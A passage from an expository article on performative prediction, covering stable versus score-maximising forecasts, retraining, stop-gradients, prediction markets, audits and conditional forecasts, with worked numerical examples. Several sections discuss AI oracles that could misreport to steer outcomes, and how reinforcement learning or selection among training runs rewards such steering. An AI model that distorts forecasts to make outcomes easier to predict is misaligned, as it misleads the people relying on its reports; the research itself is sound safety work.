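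In the inflation example with an influence of 0.3, the score-maximising report was 0.85, which led to a true chance of 0.745. If the chance stayed at 0.745, a report of 0.745 would have an expected squared error of 0.190, compared with 0.201 for a report of 0.85, so 0.85 isn't stable. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues solve a similar problem about a biased coin. If a forecast of p makes the chance of heads 0.5 + m + a(p − 0.5), the stable forecast exceeds 0.5 by m/(1 − a) and the score-maximising forecast exceeds it by m/(1 − 2a). Setting m = 0.14 and a = 0.3 gives the inflation example, with forecasts of 0.7 and 0.85.

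Treutlein and Hudson also describe a stable forecast as the outcome of a game between two parts of an oracle. One part picks the report p to maximise S(p,q), and the other picks the belief q to match f(p). At a Nash equilibrium neither part can do better by changing its own choice alone, which requires p = q = f(p). If the reporting part instead moves first and accounts for how its report will change q, it picks the score-maximising report.

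### Repeated retraining

The simplest way to look for a stable forecast is to repeatedly publish the probability that resulted from the previous forecast. Under any strictly proper scoring rule, that probability would have scored best against the latest outcomes. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues call the general procedure repeated risk minimization, and companies do something like it whenever they retrain a model on recent data.

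For inflation, f(p) = 0.7 + 0.3(p − 0.7). A first forecast of 0.9 produces a chance of 0.76, which becomes the second forecast, and so on. Other response functions give different patterns:

| Example | First forecast | Next three forecasts | Eventual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation, influence 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.76, 0.718, 0.705 | 0.7 |
| Election | 0.8 | 0.692, 0.756, 0.722 | 0.734 |
| Bank run | 0.5 | 0.476, 0.446, 0.410 | 0.1 |
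| Bank run | 0.7 | 0.718, 0.738, 0.759 | 0.9 |
| Covid-19, uncertain threshold | 0.52 | 0.4, 1, 0 | alternates between 0 and 1 |

Retraining converges from any starting point if L is below 1. It also converges from starting points near the fixed point if the slope of f there is between −1 and 1. In the inflation example, each forecast is 0.3 times as far from 0.7 as the one before. In the election, the slope at the fixed point is about −0.56, so successive forecasts fall on alternate sides of the fixed point but still converge to it. In the Covid example with the uncertain threshold, the slope at the honest forecast of 0.5 is −5, so any small error grows fivefold with each retraining.

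For models in general, whether retraining converges also depends on the loss function. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues prove that it converges if the loss is smooth and strongly convex (curved at least as much as some parabola) and the model's influence is below a limit set by the loss. They also show that retraining can fail if any one of these assumptions is dropped. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (2024) shows that training on the average of the last two rounds of data raises the limit by about 15 percent, under a related measure of influence.

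Above the limit, stable models can be very hard to find by any method. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) shows that the problem becomes as hard as finding Nash equilibria in general games, which is believed to have no efficient algorithm. This result concerns models with many parameters. For one probability and a continuous f, a forecaster can find a fixed point by bisection, checking at each midpoint p whether f(p) is above or below p.

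If the response is linear, the forecaster needs only two rounds to find the fixed point. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) shows how to calculate it from three consecutive predictions. With forecasts of 0.9, 0.76 and 0.718, the second change is 0.3 times the first, so the forecast's influence on the outcome is 0.3. The fixed point is then (0.76 − 0.3 × 0.9)/(1 − 0.3) = 0.7. The calculation fails if the response changes between rounds for reasons other than the forecast.

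Hardt also adds a penalty for large predictions, which makes retraining converge even when predictions strongly influence outcomes. Suppose visitors would watch a video for 4 minutes if the site predicted zero, and each predicted minute adds 1.5 minutes because the site promotes videos that it expects people to watch. Without a penalty, the prediction grows without limit as the model is retrained. If the penalty equals the square of the prediction, retraining settles at 8 minutes, but visitors then watch for 16. Hardt wants to recover the part of the outcome that doesn't depend on the model, such as the video's quality, rather than to make the prediction honest, and the penalised prediction remains proportional to that part. Oesterheld and colleagues reject such penalties for forecasts because a penalised scoring rule is no longer proper and would distort even forecasts that can't affect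 the outcome, such as a forecast of rain.

Retraining in public is also slow. To estimate a probability near 0.7 with a standard error of one percentage point, a forecaster needs about 2,000 comparable events in every round. In the bank example, each round on the way from 0.7 to 0.9 would include many bank runs. An expert who already knows f can do the calculation in her head and publish only the result. Treutlein and Hudson therefore treat these procedures both as ways to train a forecaster and as ways a forecaster might reason.

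### Gradient training and the stop-gradient

Neural networks usually learn by small steps. After each outcome, the training software calculates which small change to the report would have improved the score, and adjusts the model in that direction. Write y = 1 if the event happened and y = 0 if it didn't. The score is G(p) + g(p)(y − p), and its slope with respect to p is g′(p)(y − p). Averaged over outcomes with chance f(p), this becomes

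g′(p)(f(p) − p)

which, for a rule whose curvature is positive, is zero only at a fixed point. The report affected the chance of y, but y enters the calculation as a number in a dataset, so the software doesn't differentiate through that effect. Programmers call an instruction to treat a quantity as constant in this way a stop-gradient. Ordinary training on observed outcomes has one built in.

The calculation for the score-maximising forecast lets the chance move with the report:

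| Step | Outcome treated as fixed | Effect of the report counted |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score | G(p) + g(p)(q − p) | G(p) + g(p)(f(p) − p) |
| Slope of the first term | g(p) | g(p) |
| Slope of the second term | g′(p)(q − p) − g(p) | g′(p)(f(p) − p) + g(p)(f′(p) − 1) |
| Total, with q = f(p) | g′(p)(f(p) − p) | g′(p)(f(p) − p) + f′(p)g(p) |
| Inflation forecast of 0.7 | 0 | 0.12 |
| Inflation forecast of 0.85 | −0.21 | 0 |

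The last two rows use the quadratic rule and an influence of 0.3. At the honest forecast, gradient training on observed outcomes leaves the report unchanged on average, but the full gradient pushes it up. The full gradient is zero at a report of 0.85, where training on observed outcomes pushes the report back down. The full gradient has an extra term, f′(p)g(p), which is the forecaster's influence times her stake and the only source of the incentive to misreport.

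In code, the difference can be just the order of two operations. A programmer who differentiates the score of each outcome and then averages gets the left-hand column. One who averages first, using outcome probabilities that depend on the report, and then differentiates gets the right-hand column.

Small steps also converge in cases where retraining fails. Near a fixed point p*, a step of size α multiplies the distance to p* by

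1 − αg′(p*)(1 − f′(p*))

If f′(p*) is below 1 and g′(p*) is positive, this factor is between 0 and 1 for a small enough α, however steeply f slopes downwards. In the Covid example, suppose each step moves the forecast a tenth of the way towards the chance it produced. Starting from 0.52, the next three forecasts are 0.508, 0.503 and 0.501. If each step moves it half the way, the factor is −2 and the forecasts move away from 0.5 again.

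Both procedures move away from a fixed point where the slope of f is greater than 1. In the bank example, the slope at 0.6 is about 1.2, and both retraining and small steps lead to 0.1 from any start below 0.6 and to 0.9 from any start above it. Raising the first forecast from 0.59 to 0.61 therefore raises the final probability of a run from 0.1 to 0.9. The scoring rule no longer rewards the forecaster for choosing a forecast that leads to a panic, but nothing steers her away from one either.

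When each step uses a single random outcome, the forecasts fluctuate, so the proofs require step sizes that shrink over time. In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) restate earlier results showing that the average squared distance to the stable model is at most a constant divided by the number of steps, under the same kinds of condition as for retraining. Treutlein and Hudson also consider a "backwards-facing" oracle, proposed by Stuart Armstrong in 2018, which trains on its average score over all past outcomes. They prove that if its forecasts converge to a probability strictly between 0 and 1, that probability is a fixed point, provided f is continuous and the scoring rule is smooth with positive curvature there.

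### Learning without regret

Regret measures how much better a forecaster would have scored with an alternative report, so it depends on which alternative is chosen. Treutlein and Hudson compare each report p with the report that would score best if the outcome probability stayed at f(p), the value that p produced. Under the quadratic rule, the expected regret in one round is (p − f(p))², the squared inaccuracy. They prove that, under mild conditions on f and the scores, the average regret goes to zero exactly when the average inaccuracy does. The forecasts don't have to converge, so a forecaster whose average regret goes to zero could keep moving between several honest forecasts.

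Another definition of regret compares the forecaster's score with what she would have scored if she had published something else and people had responded to that instead. Under the first definition, an inflation forecaster who always reports 0.85 has an average regret of 0.011, and one who always reports the honest 0.7 has none. Under the second, the forecaster who reports 0.85 has none, and the honest one has 0.009. An algorithm described as having no regret may therefore be learning to report accurately or to steer the outcome, depending on which definition is used.

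Farina and Perdomo use a weaker version of the first definition, in which the alternative is a single model applied to all the outcomes that occurred. They show that if an algorithm has no average regret in this sense, a random choice among all the models it produces is stable on average. They assume nothing about how people respond, so f can be discontinuous. The guarantee can be achieved efficiently because the hardness result for single models does not apply to mixtures.

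In the version of the Covid example with a known threshold of one half, a forecaster can be stable on average but far from honest. A forecaster who starts at 0 and then always reports the average of all past outcomes publishes 0, 1, 0.5, 0.67, 0.5, 0.6, 0.5, 0.57 and so on. Outbreaks happen every other time, and no constant forecast would have done noticeably better on those outcomes. But an outbreak always follows a forecast of 0.5 and never follows a slightly higher one, so every forecast is wrong by at least 0.5. Under Treutlein and Hudson's stricter definition, the forecaster has large regret in every round. No forecaster could avoid this here, because f has no fixed point.

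### Markets of small traders

A market can weaken the incentive to steer by dividing the influence among many people. In Treutlein and Hudson's model, each trader submits a probability, the market publishes an average weighted by the traders' shares of the capital, and the event's chance depends on that average. A strictly proper rule scores each trader's own submission. If trader i has a share w of the capital and submits pᵢ, and the market publishes p̂, then in equilibrium

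|pᵢ − f(p̂)| ≤ w × |f′(p̂) g(pᵢ)/g′(pᵢ)|

This is the condition for a single forecaster's optimal report, with her influence multiplied by w. In the inflation example with the quadratic rule and 100 equal traders, each trader reports about 0.701 and the true chance is 0.700. A single forecaster would report 0.85.

A trader with a large share can still distort the market. The small traders then predict the resulting chance accurately, but the published average may be wrong. A reader would therefore do better to look at the small traders' submissions, but if all readers did that, the small traders would gain influence and the model would no longer describe the market. Treutlein and Hudson also assume that every trader knows f and submits only once, and they don't establish when an equilibrium exists. Traders who collude would have the same incentives as a single large trader.

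### When training rewards influence again

Reinforcement learning also trains a model on scores from observed outcomes. In a policy-gradient method, the model tries various reports, and training makes the reports that earned higher scores more likely. The algorithm compares the scores that different reports earned instead of differentiating the score of an observed outcome, so the comparison includes each report's effect on the event.

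Suppose a model randomly reports either 0.7 or 0.85 for inflation, with an influence of 0.3. The average squared errors are 0.21 and 0.201, so a policy-gradient method gradually favours 0.85, whereas ordinary gradient training would push a report of 0.85 down. The advantage is small compared with the random variation in individual outcomes, and the model would need about 6,000 trials of each report to detect it reliably. With an influence of 0.8, a report of 1 has an expected error of 0.06, and fewer than 20 trials of each report would be enough. Reinforcement learning therefore finds large opportunities to steer the outcome much sooner than small ones. The same contrast between reinforcement learning and ordinary gradient training applies to language models trained to forecast.

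A model with a learned value function, which estimates the average score of every possible report, also picks the score-maximising forecast if it learns S(p, f(p)) accurately and chooses the report with the highest value. Some researchers in performative prediction aim for this forecast deliberately. They estimate how people respond and use the full gradient, because they want the lowest possible loss and have no separate interest in honesty. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026) points out that a model's owner can check stability using only the data that the model itself produced, but to confirm that the model is optimal she must know how people would respond to every alternative.

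*Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs problems in which the only stable model has the highest loss of any model, by an arbitrarily large margin. A company graded on its prediction errors would then have a reason to abandon stable models, though a reader who wants to know the chance of an event would not.

The incentive to steer the outcome can also return through selection among training procedures. Treutlein and Hudson, citing work by Krueger and colleagues from 2020, warn that a search that ranks procedures by total score can undo a stop-gradient. Suppose predictions of an event have fixed points at 0.2 and 0.95, and two training runs with different starting points settle at one each. Their expected squared errors are 0.16 and 0.0475, so a developer who keeps the better-scoring model keeps the one whose prediction makes the event 95% likely. Neither model learned to steer the outcome,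 but choosing between them by score has the same effect. A broader search could favour procedures that produce models that steer deliberately.

When a developer needs reinforcement learning, for instance because the score isn't differentiable, Treutlein and Hudson suggest adapting a method called decoupled approval. The model would draw two reports independently, publish the first, and be scored on the second against the outcome that followed. Influencing the outcome couldn't improve the second report's score, because nobody would have seen that report.

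Even an unbroken stop-gradient only determines what training rewards. A model trained on historical data cannot influence the outcomes, so it behaves the same whether it aims to match its beliefs or to get the highest score. How it generalises determines which aim it follows once its forecasts are public. Treutlein and Hudson acknowledge this and also warn that an oracle might influence the world while finding a fixed point. They still prefer the stop-gradient to score maximisation because the oracle would report what it believes and would have no incentive to pick one fixed point over another. They think the safest oracles would predict only things they can't influence.

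### Believing what one's beliefs make true

Philosophers have studied the same problem for beliefs that are never published. Epistemic decision theory evaluates beliefs as if they were choices aimed at accuracy, usually measured with a proper scoring rule. In 2013 Hilary Greaves asked what this theory recommends when the truth of a proposition depends on how strongly someone believes it.

In her best-known case, Emily walks through a garden and sees a child playing in front of her. Ten more children sit in a summerhouse and can read her mind. Each of them will come out to play with probability 1 − x/2, where x is Emily's degree of belief that there is a child in front of her. If she is certain that there is, each comes out with probability one half, and if she is certain that there isn't, they all come out. Emily has to settle on a degree of belief in the child she sees and in each of the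 others coming out.

If she trusts her eyes, she has no error about the first child and an expected squared error of 0.25 about each of the others, for a total of 2.5. If she convinces herself that the lawn is empty, she has an error of 1 about the first child, but she can be correctly certain that the other ten will come out, so her total error is 1. For a general x, with matching beliefs about the other children, the total is 1 + 3x − 1.5x², which is lowest at x = 0. So the theory seems to require her to deny what she plainly sees. Like the performative forecaster, she trades accuracy for predictability, but here the trade is across eleven propositions.

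Greaves compared several versions of the theory. An evidential version ranks each belief by its expected accuracy given that one holds it. For a single forecast this is S(p, f(p)), so the evidential version picks the score-maximising forecast. A causal version counts only what the belief would cause and holds everything else fixed. Treutlein and Hudson show that the causal version leads to a stable forecast under two conditions. The agent must regard the event's chance as correlated with her report but not caused by it, and she must still endorse her choice after taking into account that she has made it.

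That condition fails in Emily's garden, because her belief causes the children to come out. The causal version therefore also recommends that she deny that the child she sees is there. If the children had instead decided an hour ago, using a reliable prediction of what Emily would believe, the evidential version would still recommend denial. The causal version would hold their decision fixed, so she would gain nothing by denying the child and should believe what she sees. Public forecasts are like the original case, since a newspaper's forecast of a bank run causes withdrawals, so an oracle that followed causal decision theory would still have an incentive to misreport.

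Konek and Levinstein (2017), in *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory*, reply that Greaves's puzzle conflates evaluating an epistemic state with evaluating the act of getting into it. Acts are good if they make the world better in some respect, and getting herself to deny the visible child would be a good way for Emily to increase her accuracy. But beliefs have the opposite direction of fit, since they are supposed to match the world. Konek and Levinstein argue that what it is rational to believe depends on preferences between states, and that a state gets no credit for what adopting it would bring about. On this view, Emily should be certain of the child she sees and believe to degree one half that each of the others will come out, which is also the only stable set of beliefs.

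Their reply justifies the stop-gradient by arguing that a forecast should match the world as it is once the forecast is out. This reason doesn't depend on the stop-gradient being convenient in training, but it applies less neatly to published forecasts than to private beliefs, because publishing a forecast is an act as well as a statement.

The reply also leaves open why accuracy should be measured with the truth held fixed. Well-known arguments that rational beliefs obey the laws of probability, or that people should update them on evidence by Bayes's rule, rest on calculations that hold it fixed. These arguments fail if we calculate expected accuracy the way practical decision theory calculates expected utility, by counting what each belief would bring about. *When Propriety Is Improper* (Blackwell and Drucker 2017) concludes that epistemic decision theory is really two projects that philosophers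 have confused. It argues that the project, properly understood, should drop propriety, an assumption that nearly all philosophers in the field accept. Propriety says roughly that a good measure of accuracy gives every coherent set of beliefs the highest expected accuracy when the expectation is calculated from those same beliefs.

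## Paying only for accuracy, by repeated outcomes or audits

A stop-gradient doesn't affect a forecaster who wants the highest pay, such as a human expert, so the payment itself has to change. Her expected squared error is her squared inaccuracy plus the event's unpredictability, and only the second part gives her a reason to steer the outcome. If the person asking could subtract that part from the error, her best report would be a fixed point whenever one exists.

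Suppose a video site shows a forecast p of the chance that a visitor will watch a clip to the end, and f(p) is the actual chance once visitors see that forecast. From one visitor who finishes the clip, the site learns almost nothing about whether the chance was 0.6 or 0.95. For a given report, any payment that depends on one outcome has an expected value linear in f(p). The squared inaccuracy, (p − f(p))², contains f(p)², so no such payment can match it. Two visitors who saw the same forecast are enough, because the chance that both finish is f(p)² if they choose independently.

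### The two-outcome penalty

Boeken and colleagues propose to score forecasters with an unbiased estimate of the divergence, meaning an estimate that is correct on average even if it is often wrong in a particular case. Under the quadratic rule the divergence is (p − f(p))². Let y₁ and y₂ be two independent outcomes that follow the same forecast, each coded 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The simplest estimate is the penalty

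(p − y₁)(p − y₂)

The factors are independent, so the average of their product is the product of their averages. Each factor averages p − f(p), so the penalty averages (p − f(p))².

Suppose 70 percent of visitors would watch a clip after a forecast of 0.7, and each point added to the forecast adds 0.3 points to the chance, as in the inflation example. Under the quadratic rule the best report was 0.85, which makes the true chance 0.745. The table gives the penalty for each possible result, with the probability of that result in brackets:

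| Result | Penalty | Report of 0.7 | Report of 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both watch | (1 − p)² | 0.09 (0.49) | 0.0225 (0.555) |
| Only one watches | −p(1 − p) | −0.21 (0.42) | −0.1275 (0.380) |
| Neither watches | p² | 0.49 (0.09) | 0.7225 (0.065) |
| Average penalty | (p − f(p))² | 0 | 0.011 |

A negative penalty is a bonus. The forecaster receives one when two visitors behave differently, because their disagreement is evidence that the event is hard to predict. On average, the bonus exactly cancels what she loses to unpredictability, so she no longer gains by making the clip's reception more predictable.

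### More outcomes

With n outcomes, let h be the share of them in which the event happened. Boeken and colleagues' estimate is then

(h − p)² − h(1 − h)/(n − 1)

which equals the average of the two-outcome penalty over all possible pairs. If 8 of 10 visitors watch after a forecast of 0.85, the first term is 0.0025 and the second is 0.0178, so the penalty is −0.0153. No forecast has a negative squared inaccuracy, so this estimate is certainly wrong, but such errors cancel out on average.

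The correction removes, on average, the effect of chance variation in h, which is larger when the event is less predictable. Without it, the simpler penalty (h − p)² averages (p − f(p))² + f(p)(1 − f(p))/n, so it keeps one nth of the original reward for predictability. In the video example, the best report under this simpler penalty is 0.85 with one outcome, 0.767 with two, 0.712 with ten and 0.701 with a hundred. With the correction, the best report is 0.7 for any n of two or more.

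The correction predates its use for performative forecasts. Mimori, Sasada and colleagues (2020) derived it in *Diagnostic Uncertainty Calibration* for medical images labelled by several experts, who often disagree. They tested it on a simulated predictor that always gave the true probabilities, so the penalty should have been zero. The uncorrected measure gave the predictor a substantial penalty, and the correction removed most of it even with only two labels per image. They also note that meteorologists had earlier published a related correction for checking the reliability of weather forecasts.

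Boeken and colleagues give a second estimate for outcomes that are numbers, such as travel times on a route. It takes the average distance between the observed times and times drawn at random from the forecast, then subtracts half the average distance between pairs of observed times and half the average distance between pairs of forecast times. Like the first, it needs at least two observations. For yes/no events, no fixed number of outcomes can give an estimate of the logarithmic rule's divergence that is correct on average, because the average of any quantity calculated from n outcomes is a polynomial in f(p), and that divergence isn't a polynomial.

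### What the guarantee requires

Boeken and colleagues prove that if a correct forecast exists and the underlying scoring rule is strictly proper, only correct forecasts minimise the expected divergence. An unbiased estimate of the divergence has the same expected value, so it gives the forecaster the same incentive, regardless of its variance or how few outcomes it uses. This holds however steep the response function f is, and the person requesting the forecast doesn't need to know f or the influence bound L.

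If f jumps and has no fixed point, the forecaster looks for the report with the smallest error. In the Covid example with a known threshold, that report is exactly 0.5.

The outcomes also have to be independent once the forecast is out. Visitors who watch clips together, or who follow the same recommendation from a friend, are not independent. If the correlation between outcomes is r, the two-outcome penalty averages

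(p − f(p))² + r f(p)(1 − f(p))

so a share r of the reward for predictability comes back. A correlation of 0.1 raises the best report in the video example from 0.7 to 0.712. A correlation of 1 means that the second outcome merely repeats the first, and the penalty is then the ordinary quadratic one. Negative correlation creates the opposite problem, because a forecaster who could make one visitor watch and drive the other away would always collect the bonus.

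A forecaster who doesn't know the true chance faces the same problem as one whose outcomes are correlated. Suppose she thinks a clip is equally likely to be good, in which case 80 percent of visitors will watch it, or dull, in which case 60 percent will. To her, the two visitors' choices are related, since both depend on which kind of clip it is. The penalty for an honest report of 0.7 averages 0.01, the variance of the chance. Suppose also that a report of 0.9 would put the clip on the front page, where she knows that 85 percent of visitors watch anything. That report is false, but its average penalty is only 0.0025. She no longer has a reason to prefer predictable events, but she still prefers events whose chances she knows. Boeken and colleagues' theorem excludes this case by assuming that she knows how her forecast affects the outcome.

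Researchers who study uncertainty in machine learning use the same property of pairs to measure gaps in what a model has learned. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (2024) explains that several labels per image can separate real ambiguity in the images from these gaps, which a 50–50 split of labels can't do when each image has only one. *Experts Don't Cheat* (2024) trains a model to predict pairs of independent answers to the same question. If seeing the first answer helps the model predict the second, the model hadn't learned everything it could about the question.

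The method needs several outcomes, so it can't be used for one-off events. An election happens once, and using its result twice gives the quadratic rule again. Elections in other places don't help unless the same forecast applies to them and affects their voters in the same way. In his slides *Correct Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules in Performative Prediction*, Boeken (2026) lists the need to estimate the divergence as the method's downside. The method suits a site with thousands of visitors or a road with thousands of drivers, but it is unsuitable for many of the forecasts where steering would do the most damage, such as those about bank runs, wars and national elections.

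Noise doesn't affect the theorem, but in practice it matters to a forecaster who dislikes risk. With ten visitors, the penalty for an honest report of 0.7 averages zero, but its standard deviation is 0.031, nearly three times what she loses on average by reporting 0.85. The penalty for an honest report varies less when the event is nearly certain. With two outcomes, its standard deviation is 0.25 when the event's chance is 0.5 and 0.09 when it is 0.9. Risk aversion therefore restores some of her preference for predictable events, though this effect fades as the number of outcomes grows.

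### Several fixed points and several outcomes

Every honest report has an expected penalty of zero, so a forecaster who knows the chances is indifferent between fixed points. Imagine that the newspaper in the bank-run example could observe several independent banks under the same forecast:

| Forecast of a run | True chance | Expected squared error | Expected penalty for inaccuracy alone |
|---|---|---|---|
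| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.24 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.946 | 0.054 | 0.003 |

Declaring a run certain was the best report under the quadratic rule, but it is now worse than any honest report. The forecaster is also indifferent among the honest reports, which the exponential rules never achieved. But because the payment gives no reason to prefer 0.1 to 0.9, a small outside interest, such as a bet against the bank, would determine which one the forecaster reports.

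The incentive is also weak when forecasts are nearly self-fulfilling. In the charity example, the forecast that ruins the appeal has an expected penalty of only 0.0006. The expected penalty for an honest forecast is still lower, but the difference would barely matter to a forecaster who had any reason to want the appeal to fail.

The impossibility theorem of Oesterheld and colleagues for three or more outcomes doesn't apply here, because it covers only rules that score one outcome at a time. Under such a rule, the expected score for a given report is linear in the true probabilities, so unless it is constant, the forecaster has an incentive to push them in some direction. The divergence is instead curved, with a minimum of zero at the reported probabilities, so an honest forecaster has no stake in any outcome.

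When there are several possible outcomes, the person asking calculates (p − y₁)(p − y₂) for each one and adds the results to get the penalty. On average, the penalty equals the squared straight-line distance between the reported and true probabilities. If the three-way election could take place twice under the same forecast, the average penalty would be 0.013 for reporting the false 16-point lead and zero for the honest forecast.

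### Simulated tests

Boeken and colleagues test their estimate on conditional forecasts, in which the forecaster states the event's chance under each of two possible responses. The true chances are 0.5 under the first response and 0.25 under the second. A decision-maker chooses the second response only if the forecast is at most 0.4 for the first and at least 0.4 for the second. An honest forecaster therefore brings about the first response, where the event is hardest to predict, while one who falsely reports 0.4 for both brings about the second:

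| Payment | Honest report | False report of 0.4 for both |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic score | −0.25 | −0.21 |
| Quadratic score, with some random choices | −0.24 | −0.22 |
| Expected penalty for inaccuracy alone | 0 | 0.0225 |
| The same penalty, with some random choices | 0 | 0.020 |

In the rows with random choices, the decision-maker picks a response by coin toss one time in three. With or without these random choices, the false report gains under the quadratic score and loses under the penalty for inaccuracy.

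The simulations use the version with random choices and compare the honest forecast with one that overstates both chances by 20 percentage points, whose true divergence is 0.04. They cover eleven sample sizes from 2 to 46 outcomes. The paper gives the number of simulated datasets as 10,000 in one sentence and 400 in the next. The corrected estimate was unbiased. The uncorrected estimate and a rival method that weights each score by how rarely its response occurs were both biased, but less so in larger samples.

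These tests confirm the algebra but don't involve a forecaster who responds to the payment. They also use a setting where small samples cause relatively little trouble. The estimate is undefined if a response occurs exactly once, which happens here in about a third of datasets with ten outcomes. The person asking could cancel the payment in those cases without harming the incentive, because an honest forecaster's expected penalty is zero for every usable combination of responses.

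### A "skill-free" score

A reader had suggested something similar in the comments on *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*, a post that left the incentive to predict extreme fixed points as an acknowledged unsolved problem. The reader separated points for skill from points for calibration, and asked whether a "skill-free" rule could flatten the honest-score curve. The reader predicted that this would either destroy the incentive for honesty or require scoring forecasts in batches.

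With one outcome, if the expected score for honest reporting is the same at every probability, its curve is flat and has only itself as a tangent line. Every report strictly between 0 and 1 then has the same expected score, so an honest report scores no better than any other in that range. With several outcomes under the same forecast, Boeken and colleagues' penalty gives honest reports an expected score of zero at every probability and still gives misreports a lower one.

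Scoring in batches isn't enough by itself. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) addresses a related fault in calibration measures, which compare forecasts with how often events happen. Many of these measures reward a doctor for misreporting her estimates of tumour risk so that the whole set looks better calibrated. The paper counts a measure as truthful if reporting the true probabilities gives the lowest expected error when those probabilities are fixed. But that lowest error could still differ between sets of probabilities, which would give a forecaster whose predictions affect outcomes a reason to steer towards the set where it is smallest.

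### Audits

For events that happen only once, Chan considers using audits instead, much as investigators can demand a financial institution's documents if it misreports an important figure. Chan's model adds a fine c for failing an audit to an ordinary scoring rule. The forecaster is more likely to fail the further the report p is from b, the probability of the event if nobody published a forecast.

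Suppose that probability is (p − b)². Under the quadratic rule and the drift model, in which the chance moves a share a of the way towards the forecast, the best report is

p = b + a(2b − 1)/(2c + 2 − 4a)

limited to the range 0 to 1, provided the denominator is positive. For the inflation forecaster, with b = 0.7 and a = 0.3, this gives:

| Fine c | Best report | True chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.850 | 0.745 |
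| 1 | 0.743 | 0.713 |
| 5 | 0.711 | 0.703 |
| 50 | 0.701 | 0.700 |

A fine of 1, equal to the worst possible score under the quadratic rule, removes more than two thirds of the exaggeration. But no finite fine removes all of it, because Chan's proof that b is almost never the best report holds for a fine of any size. The expected fine, like the penalty for inaccuracy, grows with the square of the misreport, so a small enough exaggeration still benefits the forecaster. At a fine of 50, she still exaggerates by about a tenth of a percentage point, and about one audit in 700,000 would catch her.

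This result depends on Chan's assumption that the probability of failing an audit equals the square of the misreport's size. If it equalled the size itself, any fine above 0.12 would make the inflation forecaster report exactly 0.7. Chan's assumption is probably closer to real audits, because auditors can hardly tell a tiny misreport from an honest difference of judgment.

Chan's own solution is to drop the scoring rule and pay the expert a fixed salary, which gives her a reason to take the job. Only audits can change her pay, so she has nothing to gain from steering, and any positive fine makes the honest report, b, her best one.

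But when publishing b would change the event, as in the election example, the audit should compare the report p with f(p), the chance of the event after p is published, rather than with b. If the expected fine is proportional to (p − f(p))², flat pay with audits gives the same incentives as Boeken and colleagues' penalty. Their repeated outcomes are a way to carry out this audit without knowing f.

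Without repeated outcomes, the auditor needs another way to recognise the right answer. Chan acknowledges that the model assumes the auditor knows the true chance, and that a false forecast may look as plausible as the true one. An auditor who could easily work out the chance of a bank run wouldn't need to pay a forecaster. Audits make more sense when the truth is hard but possible to find, because the auditor can investigate a few forecasts at random and raise the fine. If she audits one forecast in a hundred, making the fine a hundred times as large keeps the expected fine the same.

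Investigators who look through an expert's documents can compare her published forecast with her private estimates, so they don't need to know the true chance. This tests her honesty directly, but it gives her no reason to make good estimates, and she may not keep a record of them. Chan also finds it unclear how anyone would impose an audit cost on an algorithm.

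## Forecasts conditional on how people respond

Another remedy is to change the question instead of the payment. A forecast usually affects an event through some response, such as a policy or drivers' choice of road, so the person asking can request a conditional forecast, which states the event's chance under each possible response. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does this when it predicts temperatures for several emission scenarios. A conditional forecast can still influence which response occurs, but ideally it does not affect the event's chance under each response.

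### Restoring a correct answer

In the Covid example with a known threshold, every number the forecaster could publish was wrong. Boeken and colleagues instead ask for the chance of a large outbreak with social distancing and the chance without it. In this example, a large outbreak happens exactly when there is no distancing, so the correct answers are 0 and 1. If the authorities choose the response with the lower chance, they impose distancing and no large outbreak follows, as the forecaster predicted for that response.

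Boeken also gives a less extreme version, in which an outbreak has a chance of 0.8 without intervention and 0.25 with it. If the forecaster gives a single probability, the authorities intervene when it exceeds 0.5. A forecast of 0.8 therefore triggers an intervention that lowers the chance to 0.25, while a forecast of 0.25 leads to no intervention and the chance stays at 0.8. But the pair of conditional forecasts, 0.8 without intervention and 0.25 with it, is correct whatever the authorities do.

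Boeken and colleagues call an event forecast-invariant if its chance under each response is the same for every forecast. Their first theorem uses causal diagrams, which show what affects what, and assumes that no hidden factor influences both the response and the event. Under that assumption, a correct conditional forecast is guaranteed to exist if and only if, in the diagram, the forecast affects the event only through the response. If the diagram lets the forecast affect the event in any other way, they can construct a case that fits the diagram but has no correct conditional forecast.

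Suppose an alarming forecast also makes people stay at home, whatever the authorities decide. The chance of an outbreak with distancing then depends on the forecast, so the prophet's dilemma can return within that one question. The forecaster could also condition on people's own caution, but two policies and three levels of caution already require six forecasts. The theorem covers only what the diagram alone guarantees, and a fixed point still exists if people's caution changes continuously with the forecast.

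The correct forecast for a given response can also depend on what the forecaster says, if the people responding have information the forecaster lacks. Suppose a ministry can tell from hospital data whether a situation is severe or mild, but the forecaster can't see the data. The two are equally common, and with distancing, the chance of an outbreak is 50 percent in severe situations and 10 percent in mild ones. If the forecast leads the ministry to impose distancing only in severe situations, outbreaks follow distancing 50 percent of the time. If a more alarming forecast leads it to impose distancing always, outbreaks follow distancing 30 percent of the time.

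Even a correct conditional forecast may not answer the reader's question. A couple planning a wedding want to know the overall chance of an outbreak. That chance depends on how likely people are to distance, so a forecast of it is performative again. Boeken and colleagues mention that a study of Covid-19 forecasts in Germany and Poland used ordinary forecasts but looked only a short time ahead, so that new policies would have little effect on the numbers being predicted.

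### Misreporting the option nobody takes

A correct answer may exist without being the best-paid one. Boeken and colleagues adapt an example that Othman and Sandholm published in 2010. Suppose a company asks a forecaster how likely two projects are to succeed and takes the one with the higher forecast. The true chances are 0.5 for project A and 0.25 for project B. The company uses the quadratic rule to score her forecast for the project it takes:

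| Forecast for A | Forecast for B | Project taken | Chance of success | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | A | 0.5 | −0.25 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | B | 0.25 | −0.19 |

The forecaster understates A's chance of success, which leads the company to choose B, a project whose outcome is easier to predict. The company never tries A, so it never finds out that her forecast of 0.2 was wrong. Her forecast for B is exactly right, so her record looks perfectly calibrated, but the company succeeds half as often as it could.

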